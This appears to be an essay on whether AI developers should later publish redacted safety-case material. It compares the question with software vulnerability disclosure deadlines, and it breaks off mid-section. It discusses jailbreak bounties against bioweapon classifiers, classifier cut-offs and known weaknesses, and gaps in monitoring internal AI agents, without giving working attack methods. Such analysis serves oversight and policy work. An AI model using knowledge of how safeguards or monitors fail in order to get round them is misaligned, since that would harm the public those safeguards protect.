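# Delayed release of withheld AI safety case material

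## What AI developers withhold from safety cases, and what later release would mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms long before AI companies did. The author splits a broad claim, such as that a reactor is safe to run at a given power, into narrower claims and supports each one with tests, calculations or operating records. An inspector can then trace the argument from the broad claim to the evidence and look for flaws.

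Developers of the most capable AI models now publish documents that cover part of what a safety case would. These describe what a model can do, what safeguards the developer has put around it, and why the developer decided to go ahead. They also omit material, some of which could help a person cause harm with the model. Delayed release is the proposal that a developer should publish such passages later, under a rule it fixes in advance. No AI developer is known to have done this on a schedule. Experience with such rules comes mostly from software security, where researchers withhold the details of a flaw before publishing them, and from governments, which open secret files after a set number of years.

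### Why misuse makes a safety case hard to publish

Publishing a traditional safety case does not worsen most of the hazards it covers. A pump, for example, does not fail more often because its maker has published its failure rate. But when the hazard is deliberate misuse, an attacker can study the safety case, find its weakest claim and start there.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the voluntary framework that Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, uses to manage catastrophic risk. It recommends that any developer whose model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to take restrictions on the model's behaviour, or ways of catching abuse quickly, plus a strong case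 that users cannot reliably get round them with jailbreaks (techniques for defeating a model's safeguards). The obvious way to gather evidence about jailbreaks is to have people try to defeat the safeguards.

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Part of it targets the company's classifier guards, which are separate models that read the traffic to and from the main model and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks on its own at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. The company marked the goal complete on October 6, after comparing an automated attack system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison was based on whether the company's own set of jailbreaks was more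 substantial, so its best evidence that it tests these classifiers hard is a collection of ways to get past them.

To check a claim that a classifier resists attacks, a reader needs to know what the testers tried, how long they spent, what got through and what the developer did about it. An attacker would want the same information. The developer can publish hours and totals without the methods, which is enough for some purposes. But most of what the reader wanted to check is whether the testers tried the right things, and without the methods the reader has to take that on trust.

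### What Anthropic may cut, and who gets to see it

Since February 2026 the policy has required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the threats the company worries about, the evidence on what its models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was apparently still current that autumn, contains the rules on what Anthropic may cut from the public copies of these reports. The rules matter beyond Anthropic because policies of this type have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI.

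Anthropic names four grounds for a redaction.

- Legal compliance covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- Intellectual property covers technical details of models and training, trade secrets and other confidential business information.
- Public safety covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm.
- Privacy covers the personal privacy of individuals.

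The company introduces the list with "include but are not limited to", so redacting material for a fifth reason would not breach the policy. It does promise to try to keep redactions to a minimum.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also committed to disclosing the existence of each redaction in the public copy. It will only "aim to" explain the redactions briefly, and the explanations will often be "very high-level". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out before this commitment, but Anthropic says it already met it. The report's contents page lists an untitled "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

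The redactions in the August edition were uneven. Anthropic withheld one incident in full, as the journalist Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), although a review of the assessment, written by Claude and published by Anthropic, raised the possibility of publishing an abstracted version. Yet in the same report the company disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. It also acknowledged gaps in the monitoring of its internal AI agents, but kept the specific weaknesses for the unredacted copy.

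Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if the public copy omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important for judging the overall level of risk, and the loss is bad enough that someone with only that copy could not meaningfully say whether they agree with the conclusions. Insiders apply this test: the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the chief executive, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board and has no financial stake in the company. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public copy falls short.

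Significant redactions require Anthropic to bring in an outside reviewer only if the report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic applies that label, which does not depend on weapons capabilities, when it concludes either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or soon will, plausibly because of automated research. Under the text of the rule, Anthropic could therefore redact everything about biological safeguards from a Risk Report on a model with alarming skills in biology, and it would not need an outside reviewer if the model did not count as "highly capable". Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used the rule that way. The Trust can ask for a review regardless, under a power that Anthropic (2026) added in version 3.2 in April. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*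 that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

In a full review, the outside reviewer sees nearly everything. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep confidential to preserve its legal rights, and a footnote adds that sensitivity alone is not a reason to withhold material. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers assess the redactions as well as the argument, including how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons are convincing, whether they strike a fair balance with society's interest in openness, and whether any redacted passage bears on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company. The policy lets reviewers publish what they like, provided they don't disclose confidential information.

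Outside reviewers have also worked on terms that gave Anthropic more control. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. It read five passages of the February report that are missing from the public copy, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto goes well beyond what the policy provides for a full review, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

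METR had more freedom as the reviewer in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It similarly states that, except where explicitly noted, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions.

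That gives the public a competent outside opinion on whether the withheld parts change the conclusion, which is valuable. But both of METR's reviews of the August report concern what AI systems might do on their own or how they might affect the pace of research, while the details that would help a human attacker are mostly in the part on chemical and biological weapons.

These rules also give the public no prospect of reading the passages later. The sections on redaction and review in version 3.4 set no date or event that would end a redaction, and nobody has a duty to re-examine old ones. Anthropic must revisit certain past deployment decisions in later reports, but it can do so without restoring any redacted text. Nor has the company asked lawmakers to set a date. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a draft for legislation, would let companies redact trade secrets, confidential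 business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model, provided they briefly identify and justify each redaction. The missing date in Anthropic's rules is not evidence about OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, which have their own frameworks.

### Misuse details and other secrets

Redactions protect different parties, so a rule for later release has to treat them differently. Where the law forbids disclosure, the developer cannot lift the restriction on its own, however old the document. Personal details belong to the individuals concerned, whose claim to privacy does not lapse when a model goes out of service. Redacting trade secrets protects the company, so the question is how much commercial loss the public's interest in disclosure can justify.

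Withholding misuse details protects people who might become victims. Those same people have the strongest interest in knowing whether the developer was right to release the model, so the public has reasons to want both secrecy and disclosure. The reason for secrecy is that the text would help an attacker, which can stop being true. If it does, that reason no longer applies, whereas a company's wish to keep information from competitors does not lapse in the same way.

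In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), written before the company had formal Risk Reports, Anthropic said it had cut commercially sensitive text where publishing it had no commensurate public benefit. It said it had also cut text that would directly raise the risk of misuse, but did not mention weighing the public benefit of publishing that text. Anthropic's technical staff, its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR could all read the removed text, and Anthropic asked the Stress-Testing Team and METR whether the cuts were appropriate.

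Many passages could be withheld both to prevent misuse and to protect trade secrets. For example, the design of a good classifier is useful to attackers and to competitors. If a developer could choose its reason afterwards, it might keep a harmless old passage hidden by reclassifying it as a trade secret. A rule for releasing misuse details therefore needs the developer to record the reason for each cut on the day it makes it. A brief and very high-level justification may or may not include the reason for each cut.

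Anthropic withheld the monitoring weaknesses in the August report to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, so it was at least partly concerned about future models learning of them. Delaying release may do little to address that concern, since a developer can train its next model on whatever is public by then.

### One safety case with four gaps

To compare the release rules, suppose a developer wants to offer the general public a chat model that has learned a lot of biology. In its safety case, the developer argues that without safeguards the model could give a novice some real help towards a biological weapon. It argues that a classifier stops nearly all of that help, and that the model's benefits outweigh the little that still gets through. The developer publishes this outline with four redactions marked, all on the ground of public safety.

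1. The classifier's threshold. The classifier gives every exchange a score for how likely it is to concern a weapon, and blocks the exchange if the score passes a cut-off. The withheld passage contains the cut-off.
2. A known weakness. The developer's testers found one type of request that the classifier misses more often than the rest. The developer is working on a fix and released the model anyway.
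3. The biology test. The full document contains the tasks that specialists set for the model and its score on each of them.
4. The judgement. In one paragraph the developer explains why it finds the remaining risk acceptable. One sentence of that paragraph refers to the weakness.

Each has a rough counterpart in real documents. When Anthropic first described its plans for classifiers in 2024, it wrote that they would update a score while the model was still producing its answer. Such a score needs a cut-off, which determines how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless ones are blocked. In a made-up example, one setting might let through 2 dangerous requests in 100 and wrongly block 1 harmless request in 1,000. A stricter setting might let through 1 in 100 and block 5 harmless ones in 1,000, many of them from students and doctors. When a developer redacts the cut-off, nobody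 outside can discuss its choice between the two.

Any serious bug bounty turns up weaknesses like this one. As for the biology test, Anthropic concluded in the summary of its February report that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. Outsiders need the tasks and scores behind that conclusion to test it.

The fourth item is different because a developer can publish it, as Anthropic has. In the February report, the company stated that the risks from its priority threats were low and that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because that work kept it in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. Its policy commits it to such an explanation in every Risk Report. The invented developer cut the whole paragraph to withhold one sentence, though the rest would be of almost no use to an attacker. A journalist,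 a legislator or a victim's lawyer would ask for this paragraph first.

### Rules for release, and two objections

Later release would mean restoring the original words to their place in the document. A new summary would not be equivalent, because its author would write it knowing how things had turned out. Anthropic's written disclosures would need only a small change. The company already has to disclose each redaction and aims to give a reason, so it would only need to add the condition under which the passage becomes public.

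That condition could be a date, with the developer publishing the passage after a fixed period regardless of what has happened since. It could be a triggering event, such as the repair of the weakness or the retirement of the model. It could also be a schedule with exemptions, under which every passage becomes public at a set age unless the developer persuades someone with the power to refuse an exemption that the passage must stay secret.

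One objection to delayed release is that some misuse details never become safe to publish, so developers should not promise to release them, however old they are. The opposite objection is that people need the evidence while the model is in use, and that publishing it years later mostly protects the developer.

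## The case for a fixed deadline, as in software vulnerability disclosure

A fixed deadline is the simplest release rule to state, and security researchers have long used one for flaws in other people's software. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the maker first and the public later, usually by a set date. The argument for doing the same with withheld AI safety case material is that a known date pushes people to make repairs they would otherwise put off.

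### How the clock runs

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. According to its public FAQ (Project Zero, 2019), the team sends a detailed technical report to the vendor (the company or open-source project responsible for the software) and states the disclosure deadline in the report. The team keeps a copy in its issue tracker, where only team members can read the technical content. On the day of disclosure, it makes the original report public.

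From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero timed publication by a formula it called 90+30. A vendor had 90 days from notification to get a patch to users. If it did, the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out, so that people had time to install it. For example, the details of a flaw patched on day 83 would be published on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published the details that day. A vendor that could deliver a patch within a further 14 days could ask for a grace period, which moved publication to day 120. If attackers were already using the flaw against real users, the 90 days shrank to seven and the grace period to three.

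In the day-47 example, the details of the flaw become public 13 days sooner than they would have with no patch. The vendor's speed gives its customers a month to protect themselves before that happens.

Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. Willis (2020) announced that it would publish each flaw reported from January 2020 on day 90, whether the vendor took 20 days to fix it or all 90. The team added the 30-day wait the following year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the team now again publishes 90 days after the report, fixed or not, and will cut this to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Under a flat rule like this, customers of a vendor that patches on day 89 have one day to install the update before the flaw is published.

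In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days would expire. It released no technical details before the deadline. Willis, who announced the trial, was worried about delays in passing on fixes from suppliers further up the chain. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers build it into their products, and phone makers can learn from the announcement that there is a fix to ask for. *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the resulting public table, also has a column for whether the vendor had requested a grace period.

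In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that announcing a flaw without any hint of its severity could easily cause needless panic.

### Anthropic's deadlines for other people's software

Anthropic already sets a deadline of this kind for the software flaws it finds. Its Claude models search for flaws, mostly in open-source projects, and the company reports them to the maintainers after human review. According to its public ledger, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to maintainers by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629.

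The deadline for all of these was 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a shorter deadline for reports made on or after January 1, 2027, of 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and 45 days otherwise. The company aims to share details publicly with defenders when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. It will generally hold back the full technical write-up until 30 days after the patch. So if a maintainer patched a critical flaw on day 20, defenders would get details then and the full write-up would follow on about day 50.

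The policy is flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days, with seven more on request. If a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, and will publish when the deadline passes. The company can extend the wait after a patch when the fix is hard to install or the software is very widely used, and it can move deadlines in extenuating circumstances if it explains the change. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day mark.

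Both organisations shortened their deadlines because AI tools make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* also reports the researcher Marcus Hutchins's objection that maintainers under this much pressure will eventually burn out and give up.

### What the date does to a vendor

Before adopting a fixed deadline, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, on the theory that publishing before a fix exists exposes users for no good reason. (Project Zero calls this older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure.") Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The theory assumes that only the vendor and the researcher know about the flaw, but Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws. Users may therefore be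 under attack while they wait for a fix, and a deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model in which a vendor decides when to release a patch and a social planner decides how long the vendor gets before details of the flaw become public. The planner represents a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, a US centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them to vendors. The vendor bears the whole cost of patching faster but only part of users' losses from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone.

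A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that finishing the patch on day *t* costs the vendor 8,100/*t* thousand dollars, so a faster patch is more expensive. While the flaw is secret, users lose $4,000 a day to the few attackers who know of it, and a quarter of that loss falls on the vendor as lost business. The vendor minimises its own costs, 8,100/*t* + *t*, by finishing on day 90. The total cost to society is 8,100/*t* + 4*t*, which is lowest on day 45.

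Now suppose the planner announces that the details will be released on day 45, and that users lose $36,000 a day after that if they still have no patch. Waiting one day past the deadline would save the vendor about $4,000 in development but lose it $9,000 in business, so it patches on day 45. The total cost is $360,000, compared with $450,000 with no deadline. A deadline on day 10, however, would be far worse than none. Even under the heavier pressure, the vendor would take until day 30 to patch, leaving users unprotected for 20 days after the details became public and raising the total cost to $1.03 million.

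The actual paper is more general but reaches the same two results: the planner should allow less time than the vendor would like, and sometimes the patch and the disclosure fall on the same day. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, for instance by switching off the affected feature, the planner can set a shorter period. That can leave society worse off, because the users who can't protect themselves suffer more.

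*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site, to estimate how disclosure changed the timing of patches. On any given day, a vendor with an unpatched flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch if the flaw was public. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones, and vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

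Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted flaws from 2001 to 2003 using the economists' data and concluded that the curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. The disagreement may come down to which flaws become public. If finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst ones first, a plain plot will show faster fixes for privately reported flaws even if publicity helps. An estimate that accounts for severity can separate the two effects. I'd still trust the direction of the 2010 result more than its size, and its data are over twenty years old.

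Project Zero's numbers are more recent. Google reported in February 2015 that, of the 154 flaws fixed by then, vendors had fixed 85% within 90 days. The July 2025 count covers 1,927 flaws from the ten years since the team introduced the grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and 60 became public with no patch available. Project Zero describes this as 96.9% fixed under deadline, which counts the grace period. Without it, the share is 84.5%, close to the 2015 figure, although that one leaves out flaws not yet fixed. Security Magazine quoted the team's figure of 97.7% around the start of 2020.

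These figures show that vendors can work within a deadline. They are weaker evidence of how much the deadline sped up fixes, because there is no comparison group. Project Zero reports two before-and-after cases, in which one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. It also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

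### The four redactions on a 90-day clock

Suppose the developer of the biology chat model adopts the 90+30 formula and starts counting on the day it publishes the safety case with its four gaps.

Of the withheld material, the known weakness best fits the software model. If the developer retrains the classifier on day 47 to catch the type of request it used to miss, the passage goes back into the document on day 77. In software, the 30-day wait gives users time to install the fix. The classifier runs on the developer's own servers, so users have nothing to install, but outside testers could spend the month checking that the repair works. If the developer has not fixed the weakness by day 90, it has to publish the description anyway.

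That prospect is meant to make the developer hurry, but it could also lead the developer to choose a poor fix. The fastest way to close a hole in a classifier is to lower the cut-off so that it blocks more of everything. In the made-up figures for the cut-off, the stricter setting halved the dangerous requests that got through but blocked five times as many harmless ones. A developer that met the deadline this way would block more legitimate requests from students and doctors.

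A fixed deadline works well for the paragraph explaining the developer's judgement. The developer can withhold the sentence about the weakness until the deadline for disclosing that weakness, and could have published the rest on the first day. By day 77 or day 90, readers would have all of the developer's reasoning, probably while the model was still in use.

A deadline puts no useful pressure on anyone in the case of the cut-off, because there is nothing to repair. The developer could change the setting on day 89 and publish the old one the next day. Outsiders would still learn how it had balanced missed dangers against blocked students, which is most of what they wanted. But the developer would have changed a safety setting because of the deadline.

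A fixed deadline suits the biology test least. Any tasks or model answers that describe something dangerous would be as useful to an attacker on day 90 as on the first day, because biology can't be patched the way software can. Publishing the tasks would also let later models train on them, which would spoil the test. The developer could perhaps publish the scores on time and withhold the tasks, but it would then need a rule for exceptions, which a flat deadline doesn't include.

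### Who holds the clock

In software vulnerability disclosure, the party that sets the deadline is usually not the one that has to do the work. Project Zero has the vulnerability report, wants to publish it and doesn't need the vendor's permission. A developer with a redacted safety case would have both roles. It wrote the text, decides who reads it and might be embarrassed by its release. If it missed the deadline, an outsider couldn't publish the passage instead.

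A developer that sets its own release dates resembles software vendors in the decade when they chose their own dates. Printing the due date beside each redaction would be an improvement, because the developer would give up the vendors' freedom to decide as they went along, or at least make it easy to see if it backed out. Project Zero's 2025 announcements could serve as a model, with the developer publishing the reason for each redaction, the date it was made and the date it expires. Schneier's worry about panic applies here, and so does Project Zero's answer that everyone already assumes complex software has flaws. Most people who follow AI would assume the same of classifiers.

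Google has some experience of applying disclosure deadlines to itself, since Project Zero reports flaws in Chrome and Android through the same channels an outside researcher would use. Schneier pointed out that Google is not a neutral party, because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products. A reader commented on his post that half the flaws listed under the new trial were in Google's own products, and that holding Google to the same standard was critical to the team's credibility. An AI developer could likewise give control of the release dates to staff who had no part in the decision to deploy, though they would still work for the company.

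Outsiders could also hold withheld safety information, since participants in Anthropic's bug bounties know the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards consistently across many topics. But these testers report to the developer, and there is no sign that any of them can set a deadline for disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope for software flaws and directs jailbreak reports to a separate address. Anthropic's 30-day policy sets a deadline for others and doesn't generally cover reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic.

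A reviewer such as METR, which has read redacted passages, would be another candidate to hold the withheld material if its agreement allowed it to publish the passages on the due date. Project Zero's experience suggests keeping the number of holders small. By default, it refuses to share pending reports with third parties because it has seen embargoed sharing lead to more leaks and slower patches.

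Developers sometimes disclose serious failures without pressure from an outside finder. A gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed it on August 14, about four months after the gap closed, which is close to the 120 days that Project Zero allowed at most. The disclosure came in a regular Risk Report, so the reporting cycle was the nearest thing to a deadline, but Anthropic chose what the report included.

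### Weaknesses without a patch

A software patch replaces faulty code, so the published details are harmless on a machine that has it. Retraining a classifier is less conclusive. It might cut the share of a certain type of request that gets through from 10% to 2%, but a slightly different wording might raise it again. The developer then has to decide whether the problem counts as fixed, and its own deadline depends on that decision.

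Defining "fixed" in advance would help. In its 2024 bounty, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. A developer could call a weakness fixed once the original method fails that test, and ask outside testers to confirm it. The test would show whether the known method still works, but not whether a close variant does.

Some software flaws are also hard to fix by a fixed deadline. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. It extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases, and the longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor. Fixed deadlines can accommodate these cases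 because they are rare in software, but they might be the usual kind for weaknesses in AI safeguards.

The economists' model leads to the same conclusion. A deadline reduces total losses by making the patch arrive sooner. If no patch is possible, a deadline only brings forward the period when everyone knows about the flaw and users' losses are higher. People at risk from a biological weapon also can't protect themselves by switching off a feature, as software users sometimes can, which removes one of the reasons for a short deadline.

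Project Zero argues that publishing unpatched flaws has little effect on attackers. Its reports usually describe one link in an exploit chain, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. Much of this argument does not carry over to AI safety cases, because a jailbreak can be text that works when someone pastes it in. Project Zero says that attackers who reuse published bugs prefer the ones that need little further work. A developer could reduce the danger by publishing a description of the weakness on the due date and withholding the working examples, though readers would then have less to check.

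How much an attacker gains also depends on how hard the weakness is to find unaided. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between vendors, users and a hacker in which releasing an update also discloses the flaw it repairs. In that game, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. Similarly, publishing a classifier weakness that took paid specialists months to find saves an attacker far more work than publishing one that an amateur could find in an afternoon.

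When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with an assessment of the vendor's response. The vendor has in effect said that the flaw is not a security problem, so there is nothing left to protect. A developer that calls a remaining weakness acceptable in its safety case has said something similar, so under this rule it should publish the weakness at once. But the developer may have accepted the weakness partly because so few people knew about it. Publication would remove that reason, and the developer would have to reassess whether the weakness is acceptable.

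## The case for release once the danger has passed

Suppose the developer of the biology chat model replaces its classifier ten days after launch, and the new one scores exchanges in a completely different way. The old cut-off is now useless to an attacker, yet a 90-day deadline would keep it secret for another 80 days. The same deadline would release the tasks in the biology test too soon. The number of days that have passed doesn't show whether a passage is still dangerous, so on this view secrecy should end when the reason for it does, rather than on an arbitrary date.

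A release trigger is an event that ends a restriction. US rules on classified documents also let officials choose between a date and an event. Somebody has to notice the event, so a developer has to word a trigger much more carefully than a deadline.

### Retirement and availability

The natural time for a developer to publish a passage about a safeguard is when that safeguard is no longer in use anywhere. This is a demanding condition, because a developer may have taken a classifier off its own chat product while still running it for business customers, on a cloud company's platform or in an internal tool. It may also have built the new classifier from the old one, so requests that got past the old one may well get past the new one too. A careful rule would therefore require that neither the developer nor anyone it licenses still runs the safeguard, or a successor with the weakness that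 the passage describes.

If the developer has published the classifier's weights, it can't know when the last user switches the classifier off. The retirement trigger might then never fire, or at least nobody could confirm that it had.

The natural time to publish a passage about what a model can do is when people can get the same capability from models outside the developer's control. The release rule should require another model to match the developer's own on the test in the safety case, since a vague impression that rivals have caught up wouldn't be enough. The public must be able to use that model, so one that another laboratory keeps to itself wouldn't count. It must also lack effective safeguards, because a rival's model behind a good classifier gives an attacker no more help than the original did. A model with public weights would often qualify, since users can try to strip out its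 safeguards. How soon such a model will appear is an empirical question.

If a free model can help a novice towards a biological weapon, the danger is greater than when only one company had such a model. The argument for publishing the redacted passage is only that the redaction no longer protects anyone. Even that needs to be checked against the passage, because the specialists who set the biology tasks may have written down details that the free model gets wrong.

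### The July 2026 proposal for signed records

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code of conduct for safety research that includes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, sharing with vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Under delayed release, researchers disclose immediately that they are withholding material and why, then publish the material "after risks reduce or mitigations exist". Navaie wrote the code for the research that comes before a safety case, but its strictest tier covers claims used to justify deployment, so it extends to safety cases fairly easily.

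A committee decides on each restriction. Its minimum membership is the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the field. A company can put its own safety team in the expert's place if the knowledge is proprietary, though it still needs a named outside reviewer for any serious safety claim. For deployment claims, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research. The members complete and sign a record with five parts:

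1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk;
4. which of the four levels of disclosure applies;
5. a date or condition on which the committee will consider wider release.

If any part is missing, that is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee then records in a public log the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of the members who signed. An outsider can contest the restriction, the committee's independence, or an extension past the re-evaluation date. Any challenge leads to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

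This would be a considerable change from Anthropic's current rules, which require the company to disclose each redaction but don't say when to review it. It still isn't a release rule, because the fifth part commits the committee only to reconsider, and the committee could extend the restriction every time. Anyone contesting an extension would have to argue about a threat model that the log doesn't contain. Navaie describes the log once as including a re-evaluation date and once as including a date or a condition. The log would need to show any condition, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell when it had been met.

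Navaie supports the proposal mainly by analogy. Drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects, and medical review boards tie decisions to named people, who have a reputation to lose. Navaie also ran a small test of the code's scoring system on eight influential papers on AI alignment. A second person independently scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83% of the 24 scores they both gave. The two papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, scored zero for transparency.

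In the test, two people applied the scoring system in roughly the same way to a very small sample. Navaie reports no trial of the committee, the log or the right to contest. The last of four planned stages is a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory, and Navaie asks readers to treat the code as a proposal with undemonstrated benefits until the later stages are complete. Navaie also expects a laboratory that adopts the code alone to take on burdens that its rivals avoid, and so looks to journals, funders and regulators to require it.

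### How OpenAI released GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could continue almost any piece of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but set no release date for the full model.

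OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, describes the stages as a way to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, OpenAI listed the factors behind its decision on the next size up, including how easily people could use each version, evidence of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others would build and publish something similar. It thought many groups could already train a model as capable as the version it was releasing.

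Availability was therefore one consideration among several, and OpenAI found it hard to measure. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it said these conversations were difficult because they concerned proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to ask. Private replications are hard to verify, so they are a poor basis for a release trigger. A trigger that counts only publicly available models would be much easier to check.

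Larger language models came out between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its staged plan so that other developers would have a complete test case. Under a strict availability trigger, it might have had to publish the full model up to three months earlier, depending on how capable those larger models were.

Because OpenAI had no written condition for release, it could also weigh similar evidence differently at different times. In August it reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and said such results made it more cautious. In November the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a new survey, against 6.72 for the next largest model. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Both interpretations are defensible, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used them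 to predict the release date.

A written condition for release could also have gone wrong. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Its own detector reached about 95% in November, which it considered too low for use without other checks. If OpenAI had promised to release the model only when detection was reliable, it would have had to withhold it long after larger models were public. Instead, it released the model after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it couldn't be aware of all threats.

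OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 involved model weights, so only part of the approach carries over to the text of a safety case. A developer could still publish in stages, starting with a general description of a weakness, then the method that exploited it, and finally the working examples. But each release of GPT-2 produced evidence for the next decision, because thousands of people could try the model and researchers could study what they did. Publishing a paragraph about a classifier would produce far less evidence of that kind. Replication also works differently, because other groups could train a model similar to GPT-2 but could not reconstruct a developer's reasons for accepting a risk by building their own model.

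Both weights and text can leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 12 days after its maker first offered hosted access. If a withheld passage leaks, attackers may be able to read it while it is still missing from the official copy. A developer could let a confirmed leak trigger the passage's release, although confirming the leak would draw attention to the leaked text.

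### The change to the terms of Project Glasswing

The second case involved information rather than weights, and took weeks. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with about 50 organisations. The programme gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they can protect their own systems. Their agreements contained confidentiality terms. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, critics argued that these terms left smaller organisations outside the programme exposed.

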